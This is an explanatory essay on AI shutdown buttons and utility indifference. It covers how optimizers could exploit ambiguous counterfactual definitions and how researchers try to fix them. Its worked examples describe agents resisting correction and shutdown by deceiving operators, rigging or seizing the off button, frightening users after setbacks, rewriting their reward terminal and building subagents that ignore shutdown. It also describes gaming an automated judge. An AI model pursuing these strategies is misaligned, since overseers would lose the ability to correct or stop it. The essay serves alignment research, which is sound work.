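# How strong optimizers could exploit ambiguity in how counterfactuals are defined

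## What it means for a goal to refer to a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that may be false. In the counterfactual "If the brakes had worked, the car would have stopped", the antecedent is "if the brakes had worked". People use counterfactuals to assign blame or to judge whether a medicine helped, and they mostly agree on the meaning well enough that they don't need a definition.

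Designers of AI systems do need a definition, because some of the goals they have proposed contain a counterfactual that a machine has to compute. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that does its job but lets its operators shut it down or change its goal. The agent can refuse these updates without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value the action would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. A shutdown therefore never lowers the agent's reward, and the agent gains nothing by preventing one. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a counterfactual about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The score is the outcome of the chosen action minus β times a harm rate, where harm is measured relative to a reference action and β sets the weight of the penalty.

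Phrases like "if the agent had refused" can be interpreted in more than one way. An agent that searches hard for high scores may exploit this ambiguity, that is, use it to raise the score its goal assigns without bringing about what its designers meant.

Agents also use counterfactuals when they choose actions. Any agent that plans compares what would happen under each of its possible actions, and it takes at most one of them. A chess program does this even though its goal, winning, contains no counterfactual. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a safety mechanism into this choice. The agent works out which action would be best in a world model that deliberately differs from reality, then performs that action in the real world. Holtman contrasts this with earlier designs that add counterfactual terms to the reward. A toy example in the same work uses a green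 die and a red die, and a counterfactual game in which the red die shows six on every face. With the same green throw, the counterfactual total beats the real one with probability 5/6. A gambler who chose bets for the real game by working out which would be best in the counterfactual game would be planning counterfactually, even though the payouts would depend only on the real throws.

The goal and the choice can use different definitions of a counterfactual, and repairing one does not repair the other.

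### Conditioning, intervention and structural causal models

The two best-known ways to suppose an event are conditioning and intervention. Conditioning, written P(Y | X), treats the event as evidence and updates on it. Intervention, written P(Y | do(X)), sets the event from outside and cuts its links to its causes. Intervention therefore requires some account of what causes what. A structural causal model provides this with a set of equations, with random background inputs, that specify how each variable arises from its causes.

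Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a model with three equations:

- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

The background inputs U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, let X be a day's temperature, Y the number of visitors to a park and Z ice cream sales, each measured as a departure from its average. Warmer weather brings more visitors, and both warmth and visitors raise sales.

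Now suppose Y is 3. Under conditioning, a crowd is evidence of a warm day. Warmth and chance contribute equally to the crowd, so the best estimate of X is 1.5, and expected sales are 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Under intervention, someone has bused the visitors in, so the crowd is not evidence about the weather. X keeps its average of 0, and expected sales are 3. Both answers are correct, but the first is 50% higher than the second.

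Neither is yet a statement about a particular day. The standard procedure for making one has three steps. Suppose the actual day had X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and we want to know what sales would have been with 3 visitors.

1. Infer the background inputs from what happened (abduction). Here U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1.
2. Change the equation for the antecedent (action). Y = X + U₂ becomes Y = 3.
3. Recompute everything with the old inputs (prediction). X stays at 1, and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

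The 3 matches the intervention's average only because this day's extra warmth and its bad luck in sales happen to cancel. The procedure is also a convention. If we instead leave all three equations alone and change the background inputs, Z can be 3, 3.5 or 4, depending on which inputs we change. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in such a model, and that the answers depend heavily on the model's details, including how the background noise enters.

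The same split runs through theories of choice. In Newcomb's problem a player can take an opaque box alone, or the opaque box together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with a 99% record has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the rival theories as formulas. Evidential decision theory maximizes E[U | D = d], the expected utility given the news that the decision is d. One box then looks worth $990,000, and two look worth $11,000. Causal decision theory maximizes E[U | do(D = d)]. The decision cannot change what is already in the box, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the box holds. Functional decision theory intervenes one level up, on the rule that produces the decision, and so on the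 prediction as well; it takes one box. (An agent that can prove what it will do must suppose something logically impossible, which neither plain conditioning nor plain intervention was built for.)

With this notation the mixing of definitions is easy to write down. Take an agent whose goal is some value V on the supposition that nobody presses its off button. Let A be its action and B the pressing of the button. An agent that chooses causally might maximize either of these:

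- E[V | do(A = a), B = no]
- E[V | do(A = a), do(B = no)]

The choice works the same way in both lines. In the first line, the unpressed button is evidence about the operators, who may be content, asleep, or locked out of the room, but in the second it is not. Even careful decision theory can't determine which of the two the designers meant.

### A judge's order to disregard a remark

Human instructions have the same gap. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed how wide it can be in a 2021 courtroom example. RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a brawl with the Capulet gang, and the judge tells the jurors to reason as if he had not.

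One juror believes that anyone who joined the brawl is almost certainly of bad character, and that an accused of bad character is, given the other evidence, almost certainly guilty. The juror takes the exchange between the journalist and the judge as strong evidence that RM was in the brawl, since the exchange would hardly have happened otherwise. The juror has also seen RM's Montague gang tattoo and knows that every Montague was there. Armstrong gives four readings of the judge's order.

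In a **causal counterfactual**, the juror sets "RM brawled" to false and cuts it off from its causes. The juror still heard the journalist and the judge, and the best remaining explanation for their words is a conspiracy against RM. Framing him would be unnecessary if he were guilty, so the juror acquits. The tattoo leads the juror to believe that RM is a Montague, that all Montagues brawled and that RM did not, which is inelegant but doesn't change the verdict. Even that depends on how one draws the causal graph. If the brawl was the gang's initiation rite, then brawling causes membership, and setting "RM brawled" to false no longer cuts the link between the two.

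On the **evidential** reading, the juror supposes that RM did not brawl, without cutting any causal links. The juror still needs the conspiracy, and now also has to explain the tattoo, perhaps by supposing that a mad tattooist marks people in their sleep. In a city where that happens, the rest of the evidence seems unreliable too, so the juror acquits with even more conviction.

Under the **closest world** reading, the juror imagines the most similar trial in which RM stayed out of the brawl, and no longer tries to explain the actual observations. In that trial there is no tattoo and the journalist never mentions a brawl. The juror decides on the remaining evidence and may well return a guilty verdict. This reading needs a measure of distance between worlds.

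**Closest model.** Suppose the juror is RM's childhood friend, who watched him plan the brawl for days and saw it happen. To imagine that the brawl never happened, the friend would have to discard years of memories. Armstrong compares this to asking a palaeontologist to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can do this, but an expert who has spent a career on evidence for 66 million cannot without rejecting much else they know. The friend can avoid this problem by reasoning as a juror without the special knowledge would, judging an accused they had never met. The verdict again rests on the evidence that remains once the friend's private knowledge is excluded.

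All four obey the words of the order, but two of them acquit for reasons that have nothing to do with the killing. The purpose of the order, a fair trial, favors the last two, but that purpose appears nowhere in the phrase "as if he had not".

The instruction "use the causal counterfactual" is still incomplete, because it leaves open whether the juror should take observations into account before or after making the cut. In Armstrong's causal reading, the juror makes the cut and then still treats the journalist's remark as an observation to explain. In the three-step procedure, the juror uses the observations first and then recomputes everything downstream of the brawl. That includes the remark, so in the recomputed trial the journalist has nothing to blurt out and the conspiracy never arises.

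If a defense lawyer knows that jurors reason in Armstrong's causal way, the lawyer's best strategy is to provoke the damning remark and have the judge strike it. A more damning remark takes a bigger conspiracy to explain.

### Events that an agent can rig

The lawyer profits by changing the evidence around a supposed event. A more direct method is to change the probability of the event itself. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines when an agent can do this. It represents an event X by an indicator, which assigns to every complete history of what the agent did and saw the probability that X happened in that history. Given a policy π (a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of observations) and a history h so far, the indicator has an expected value. The event is unriggable if, for every h, that expected value is the same under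 every policy, and riggable otherwise.

The running example is a robot at the door of a concert. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot can hand out an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID, which loses it 1 point. When it does not check, human staff check 1% of the time, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point from the robot for it. Later the same robot tends the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one.

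If the robot sorts people honestly by their looks, it expects 149/300 of a point per person, about 0.50. If it gives everybody a wristband, it expects 0.99. The expected indicator of "this person has a wristband" is 0.5 under the first policy and 0.995 under the second, so the event is riggable, and a robot that maximizes its score will rig it. The expected indicator of "this person is an adult" is 0.5 at the door under both policies, because the robot can't change anyone's age. A goal that applies only if nobody presses a button can be rigged in the same way as the wristband goal whenever the agent can influence whether someone presses it.

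The idea also applies to agents that learn their goals as they go. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues imagine a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, asking the mother teaches the child nothing, and the child is choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask.

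Being unriggable is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it constrains only an average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which color an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that its goal becomes a win for its opponent. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, calling a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment. The child's question has this property if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either one then only reveals what both think.

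### Does the definition hold up under harder search?

Checking for riggability catches one kind of exploitation but not others, such as the defense lawyer's trick, and it is hard to list all the kinds in advance. A more general test is whether searching harder for a high score creates a gap between the value the definition assigns and the value the designers intended.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines such a gap as a policy's expected score under the measure in use minus its expected score under the true one. The size of the gap matters less than how the error varies across actions. Adding the same positive constant to every score under the measure in use widens the gap but leaves the ranking of the options and the agent's behavior unchanged, so a counterfactual with only this kind of error is harmless. An error that varies across actions is dangerous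 because a search for high scores will drift toward the actions that the counterfactual overrates.

How soon an agent finds a flaw in the definition depends on how hard it searches. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw and scores above all the honest plans. An agent that tries 10 random plans and keeps the best will hit the flaw about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 plans the figure is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is above 99.99%, even though the definition and the agent's goal are the same. Tests on the first agent would almost certainly have missed the flaw. The agent doesn't need to understand the flaw to exploit it, because keeping whatever scores well is enough. In a production system that Wahi describes, one revision of a language model's prompt adopted the vocabulary favored by an automated judge, and the model's pass rate with that judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's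 precision in finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also explain, in *Embedded Agency*, why the problem can appear suddenly. A measure may track the intended value well across ordinary options and diverge from it only among extreme ones, which weak search never reaches. Jurors who reason causally, for example, would do no great harm in a court where nobody was trying to game them. A proposal should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, as the system's abilities change, a property Garrabrant calls robustness to scale. One way to check for it is to imagine that the agent really did maximize the function and consider what it would do.

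There is a reasonable case against insisting on such a strict standard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a flawed, fixed goal about outcomes causes catastrophe, while random or simple behavior under the same conditions is safe. It also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The theorem covers outcome-based goals in general and assumes an agent that finds the true maximum, which no real system does. So a definition that breaks under unlimited search could still be good enough for a system of modest ability. Garrabrant also allows for this, provided the builders know they are relying on the system's limited ability. The right limit is hard to find, because tests with weaker search give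 little warning of a flaw that only strong search can reach.

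## Supposing an event by conditioning on it

Conditioning is easy for a designer to use because it doesn't require drawing or defending a causal graph. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that X happens, so any system that assigns probabilities to outcomes can already compute it. Two analysts who disagree about why park crowds and ice cream sales go together will still make the same forecast for a crowded day if they work from the same records. In the courtroom example, the causal juror's answer depended on whether the brawl was an initiation rite, a question the evidential juror can ignore.

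Evidential decision theorists go further and recommend choosing actions by conditioning on them. Their best argument is Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box nearly always leave far richer than people who take both. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, and the two sides have argued about this for decades.

### A shutdown button with compensation

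*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses conditioning to write a goal for an agent with an off button. In its model, the agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which they did before taking a second action. One utility function, U_N, scores normal work, and another, U_S, scores shutting down. The programmers want a button because U_N is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong.

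The obvious way to combine them, using U_N if nobody presses and U_S if somebody does, fails because the agent then cares which one applies. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers press half the time. The agent expects 5. If it can give up 1 unit of work to deceive the programmers so that they press only 10% of the time, it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Making shutdown worth 20 reverses the problem. An agent that leaves the programmers alone now expects 15, and one that gives up 1 unit of work to provoke them into pressing 90% of the time expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

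Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction term f(a₁), building on an idea of Armstrong's called utility indifference:

- If nobody presses, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses, U = U_S + f(a₁).
- f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would expect from normal work, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. If nobody presses, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a₁]. If somebody presses, it is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which also equals E[U_N | no press; a₁] because the two U_S terms cancel. The expected value of U therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a press, which removes the incentive to manipulate it. In the example above, leaving the programmers alone is now worth 10 and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9.

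The correction depends only on the first action, so it can't affect the choice of the second. After a press, the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down. Before that, it chooses a₁ to maximize E[U_N | no press; a₁], exactly as if it were maximizing U_N and were certain that nobody would press.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues themselves found a flaw in that goal. Suppose the agent will see the result of a coin toss that it can't influence, and U_N awards 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent chooses between two actions.

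The optimizer can just watch the coin. Whether the programmers press doesn't depend on the toss, so the coin lands heads in half of the outcomes where they don't press, and watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The agent can instead build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. "Heads and no press" then has probability 0.5, and "tails and no press" has probability 0. The probability of heads given no press is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1, so the arm is worth 10, and the agent builds it. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the agent shuts down and the correction term raises its score to 10.

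If someone else had already built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it for the same reason.

The more control the agent has over when the button is pressed, the more it can gain from this exploit. Suppose it has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery and an arm that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Its score is then the full value of the jackpot. An agent that can't reach the button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things turn out worse than it expected, so that the programmers press the button. And if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after events that U_N rates very highly, the agent gains by changing the programmers.

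Checking whether the event is riggable may not detect this. Suppose the programmers would have pressed half the time anyway, regardless of the coin, and the arm takes over from them. The chance of a press is 1/2 whichever action the agent takes, and nothing it does later changes that, so the press is unriggable by Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition. The arm still doubles the score, because it changes which outcomes include a press without changing how many do.

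Fixing the weight of each case in advance doesn't help either. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers an agent that maximizes 0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press], whatever the real chance of a press. In its example, an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The asteroid then misses in every outcome where the button isn't pressed, so the first term rises as if the agent had deflected it.

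### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the arm to the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 charge that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". A man follows such a policy if he avoids doctors because people who visit doctors are more often ill. Learning that he had stayed at home would be good news about his health, but staying at home doesn't improve it.

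Evidentialists reply with the tickle defense. The man already knows his symptoms, and given those symptoms, his decision to see a doctor is no further evidence about whether he is ill. So if he conditions on everything he knows, he should go. Where a correlation remains even after this conditioning, as in Newcomb's problem, evidentialists accept the resulting recommendation and point out that people who follow it win more money on average.

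A simpler reply in the case of the arm is that evidential decision theory doesn't recommend building it. An evidentialist whose goal is plain U_N compares the expected value given watching with the expected value given building. Building an arm is no evidence that the coin will land heads, so both are 5. But a causal decision theorist whose goal includes the correction term would build the arm, since building it causes a higher U. The news management comes from the goal, which conditions on an event that happens after both the coin toss and the agent's action, so giving the agent a different decision theory wouldn't fix the flaw.

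The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor showed with another example that the agent doesn't have to press the button itself. An agent whose goal is to have paperclips made builds a subagent and then sleeps through the rest of the game. The subagent draws 1 to 10 units of material, with each number equally likely, and each unit makes one paperclip. A button changes the sleeping agent's goal from paperclips to staples, with compensation, and the subagent can always make 42 staples.

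A subagent that never presses makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Suppose instead that the sleeping agent has designed it to press after any draw of 5 or less, and then to make staples. The unpressed draws run from 6 to 10 and average 8. After a press, the agent's score is 42 for the staples, minus the 42 it expected from staples, plus the 8 it expected from paperclips given no press. The agent therefore scores 8 on average whether or not the press happens, up from 5.5. But the subagent makes paperclips only half the time, so average production falls from 5.5 to 4.

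### Computing the compensation at the moment of the press

In Taylor's example the compensation is an average over draws, even though the subagent knows its draw by the time it presses. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino game to explain why this timing matters. A coin lies under a cloth. A blue box contains $100 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The player gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, which swaps it for a red box. To make the player indifferent, the attendant puts $50 in the red box, the expected value of the blue one. Then the attendant lifts the cloth. If the coin shows tails, the player will press the button to get $50 instead of nothing, and if it shows heads, the player will stop anyone from pressing it. Playing this way earns $75 on average.

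An attendant who filled the red box after lifting the cloth would put in $100 for heads and nothing for tails, and the player would have no reason to care about the button. The same repair works for the other two examples:

- In the coin-and-arm case, a press after tails now pays 0, because continuing normal work after tails would have been worth 0. The arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.
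- In Taylor's case, a press after a draw of 3 pays 3. The pressed draws average 3 and the unpressed ones 8, so the strategy scores 5.5, the same as never pressing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a formal version for an agent that switches from an old reward R to a new reward R′ at a fixed time. Just after the switch, the agent receives a one-off correction:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

Here h is the actual history up to that point. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could have expected from there under the old reward R, and V(R′, π, h) is what it expects under the new reward R′, given its policy π. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. For example, if their concert robot switches from checking ages at the door to serving drinks at the bar, the correction cancels anything it would gain at the bar from having handed out extra wristbands at the door.

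The repair is similar to the tickle defense, since in both cases using everything one knows removes the benefit of exploiting a correlation. But it is no longer plain conditioning on "no press". V*(R, h) is the value of continuing to pursue the old goal from a point at which the agent has dropped it. Computing that value requires a model of how the agent's behavior affects what happens next, and conditioning was originally attractive because it didn't require such a model.

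### Is the shutdown problem still open?

In 2025 Vladimir Slepnev restated the repaired scheme as a story about two people in London. Bob is on his way to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice is elsewhere in the city with a radio transmitter. If anyone presses its button, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. A device records Bob's location at that moment, estimates the travel time to each place, and adjusts his pay to keep his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

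Bob gains nothing by interfering with the button at any point. If traffic slows him down, the device accounts for the traffic when it calculates his pay. The device doesn't need special powers, because the scheme could be a payment rule fixed in advance, or an actuary could work out the pay afterwards.

Slepnev was responding to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article describes the search for an AI that lets people switch it from one utility function to another, and reports that workshops full of mathematicians produced no really good idea. Scaling the two functions to be equally attractive works only for a moment, because the next setback makes shutdown more attractive. Another proposal is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has a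 reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that setbacks coincide with button presses.

Slepnev argued that computing the compensation at the moment of the press fully solves the narrow problem, and wondered why the book implied that the problem was open. The argument looks right for the narrow problem. A setback lowers the compensation by as much as it lowers the value of carrying on, so Bob has no reason to want a press after a setback and would gain nothing by terrifying Alice.

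The supplement also requires that the AI would keep the switching code if it could rewrite itself, and would install the same button in any robots it built. Bob wouldn't give up anything to do either. Slepnev points out that Bob wouldn't even give up one minute to take a route that passes near both destinations, because he knows his pay will adjust. Soares and colleagues found the same problem in 2015. An agent writing the control software for heavy machinery wouldn't give up anything to make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button, because the correction term makes up for whatever the agent loses if the button is pressed. They expected this problem to be harder to fix than the news management, and the repair doesn't solve it.

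Holtman takes a position similar to Slepnev's and argues that the 2015 design failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a causal counterfactual (the subject of the next section). In Holtman's view, later papers on indifference contain correct designs. Holtman also notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, has never proved that the problem is unsolvable. That is a fair reading of the 2015 paper, whose theorems cover only particular constructions.

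### What the repair leaves exposed

The compensation depends on an estimate, so an agent can profit by corrupting whatever produces the estimate, as Armstrong acknowledged in his exchange with Taylor. For example, Bob could feed the device a false map. He can also profit without tampering if he has information the device lacks. Suppose the device estimates 20 minutes to the bridge and 30 to the cathedral, but Bob has just seen that the road to the bridge is closed and the detour takes an hour. If nobody presses the button, he reaches the bridge in 60 minutes. If somebody does, he reaches the cathedral in 30 and collects an extra £10, which makes him £40 better off, so he has a good reason to find Alice. An agent that searches hard will find many such errors, and each one restores its incentive to control the button.

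The correction is also unstable in an agent that can edit itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that such an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent keeps a little of that value and has a small incentive to keep the correction.

Bets on the button cause a more basic problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two reasonable requirements conflict. The first, sane betting, is that if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent should choose the one with the higher expected utility. The second, indifference to the event, is that the agent should choose one action over another if its expected utility is higher both given that the event happens and given that it doesn't.

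The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent sends a courier to one of the two countries with a bet on one side or the other. The courier is such an eloquent pacifist that the country he visits has a 90% chance of losing, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to | Bet is on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
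| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires preferring the second row to the first, and the fourth to the third. Indifference requires preferring the third row to the second, since the third is better whoever wins, and the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can always meet both requirements.

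The 2015 agent meets the indifference requirement but makes terrible bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million paperclips if somebody does, even when somebody is very likely to press it.

Bob faces the same choice once he can bet. Suppose a stranger offers him £1 if the button stays unpressed until midnight, in return for £1,000 if Alice presses it. If the compensation covers his losses on the bet, Bob should accept at any odds. If it doesn't, he will judge the bet sensibly, but once he has placed one he has a reason to interfere with the transmitter. A designer can choose which of these faults to accept, or can reject the second requirement because it is written in terms of conditioning. Keeping the agent away from such bets doesn't fully solve the problem, since almost any plan that a shutdown would harm is in effect a bet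 on the button.

### Events with little or no probability

Conditioning on an event means dividing by its probability, so the result is undefined when that probability is zero. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button however the coin lands, the 2015 correction term contains 0/0. A working program still has to return something, and if it returns a high default value, the agent can get that value by making the press certain.

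When the probability is small but not zero, the answer exists but can be bizarre. For example, a factory's operators might press the button at six every evening to end the agent's shift. On an ordinary evening, they forget 1 time in 100. On one evening in 1,000, an emergency has emptied the building, so nobody presses it. Given no press, the chance that the building is empty is about 9%. If the operators improve and forget only 1 time in 100,000, that chance rises to about 99%. An agent that maximizes E[U_N | no press] would then plan almost entirely for an empty building, and might run heavy machinery through corridors that are in fact full of people. The juror who had to believe in a mad tattooist was in the same position, because the supposition had ruled out the ordinary explanations and left only strange ones.

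The agent can bring this about itself. If it works faster in an empty building, it can raise its score by sending the operators a daily reminder to press the button.

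## Supposing an event by intervening on it

When an agent supposes by intervention that nobody presses its off button, its beliefs about a coin flip, the weather or the operators' mood don't change. It therefore gains nothing by making the button press depend on whether it gets lucky.

In the example of the coin and the arm that presses the button on tails, conditioning on "no press" made building the arm worth 10 and watching only 5. To compute E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] instead, the agent replaces the rule that decides the button's state with "unpressed" and leaves the rule for the coin unchanged. If the agent builds the arm, it still swings on tails, but the button stays unpressed in the supposed case. Tails therefore still counts, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If building the arm lowers utility at all, the agent does better by watching.

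Other exploits of conditioning fail for the same reason. A lottery ticket with one chance in a million is worth a millionth of the jackpot, whatever the agent has attached to the button. In the factory, the chance that an emergency empties the building on a given evening stays at 0.1% however reliably the operators press the button, so the agent gains nothing by reminding them. The calculation also works when a press is certain, because it never divides by the probability of "no press".

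### A term for each state of the button

An agent that maximizes only E[U_N | do(no press)] has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyze a goal with a second term, which they call causal indifference:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The designers fix the weights of the two terms, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the actual probability of a button press. Fixed weights failed under conditioning because an agent could commit to pressing the button if an asteroid hit Earth. Intervening on the button leaves the asteroid 99% likely to hit in both terms.

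The second term also gives the agent a reason to make its heavy machinery stoppable, which the 2015 agent lacked. Suppose normal work is worth 10, adding code that stops the machinery reduces that value by 0.1, and U_S is 10 if everything stops and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 9.9 + 10 = 19.9 with the code and 10 + 0 = 10 without it. For the same reason, the agent has reason not to build subagents that ignore the button.

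Jessica Taylor described this kind of agent in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). Until the moment when someone might press the button, the agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions, because it will soon learn which utility function to pursue.

### Ignoring the effect through one channel

Designers may prefer weights that match the real chance of a press. Chris Olah, an AI researcher, had an idea for such a goal, and Taylor helped to formalize it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent maximizes U but ignores any effect its action has through one chosen channel. The channel could be the off button or the program that computes the agent's reward. In the second case, the agent would have no reason to rewrite the program.

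Let A be an action, B the state of the channel and C the outcome. Let d be a mix of actions, that is, a probability for each. The value of a mix d′ against d is:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The calculation draws one action from d to determine whether the button is pressed, and another from d′ to determine everything else. A mix d is optimal if no d′ scores higher against it than d does. An optimal mix is a fixed point because it must be a best response to the button odds it produces. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such mix exists, and finding one is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium.

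Taylor's example is a game with four actions. U counts paperclips if the button stays up, and rewards shutting down if it goes down.

| Action | Real effect on the button | U if unpressed | U if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Goes down, because people press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 |

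No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down immediately or destroys the button, the button stays up, in which case making 10 paperclips would be better. If it makes 10 paperclips or presses the button itself, the button goes down, in which case shutting down immediately would be better.

Now let p be the probability of a press. Shutting down at once is worth 10p and making 10 paperclips is worth 10(1 − p), so the agent is indifferent between them when p = 1/2. Both are then worth 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it. An agent that chooses between immediate shutdown and full production with equal probability causes a press half the time, which is consistent with p = 1/2.

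The agent calculates a score of 5, but its actual U is always 0. Either it shuts down with the button up, having made no paperclips, or it makes paperclips and people press the button. An ordinary maximizer would destroy the button and score 9. With the mix, the agent leaves the button alone, as Olah and Taylor intended, but half the time it shuts down when nobody has asked it to.

In a longer version with ten steps, people press the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips, and the agent can see them do it. Taylor's proposed solution was to make 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, for a score of 5. That mix is not stable, because with even odds of a press, an agent can score 6 by making 8, looking at the button, and then either stopping or making 2 more. The stable mix starts full production with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down at once. It scores 50/9 (about 5.6)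 in the calculation and 10/9 in reality.

### Planning in an edited world

Holtman avoids the fixed point by choosing the edited world directly. The designer alters a copy of the agent's model of its surroundings, and the agent plans in this altered copy, called the planning world.

For a stop button, the designer leaves the stopping mechanism out of the planning world, so people there can press the button but the agent carries on working. The agent therefore plans as though a press didn't matter and makes no effort to prevent one. In reality, a press switches the agent into a mode where it does nothing. Holtman cuts the arrows that lead out of the button, whereas an ordinary intervention cuts those that lead into it.

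Holtman applies the same method to a terminal through which people can update the agent's reward function. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 per paperclip, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips now or use this step to type in a new function that gives 10^10000 per step. If the agent expects the terminal to determine its future rewards, it types in the new function. It would even fight its operators for the terminal if it had only a 1% chance of winning. In the edited world, the current function determines the reward at every future step. Typing in a new function then brings no reward now and doesn't increase later rewards, so the agent makes paperclips.

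Readers can check the result on the diagram. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the terminal's signal to a reward, the agent has no direct reason to control that signal.

But the planning world for the stop button has no term for a successful shutdown, so a subagent without a button looks good in it. Holtman says the general problem of stopping subagents remains unsolved. An additional safeguard shuts down the main agent if its expected score in the planning world rises above a set limit. That could catch a dangerous plan to build subagents, provided the safeguard triggers before the first subagent starts running.

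### Two subagents that suppose different things

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, proposed splitting the agent into two subagents instead of adding up two terms. One maximizes E[u₁ | do(unpressed)], where u₁ rewards normal work, and the other maximizes E[u₂ | do(pressed)], where u₂ rewards shutting down. If either subagent vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead.

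One subagent acts as though the button will certainly be pressed, and the other as though it certainly won't be. They will therefore agree that whichever turns out to be right gets full control afterwards. Until then, neither will accept an action that is worse for it than the default. For example, the shutdown subagent would normally veto a successor that ignores the button, because such a successor does badly under u₂.

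A critic suggested that the two subagents could still conspire. Consider three equally likely cases. People press the button in the first case and don't in the second, and both utilities are 0 in each. In the third, the agent wins a lottery that gives it control of the button, adds 6 to u₁ and takes 6 from u₂. If the subagents agree not to press in the third case, both seem to gain, because E[u₁ | unpressed] is 3 instead of 0 and E[u₂ | pressed] is 0 instead of −3.

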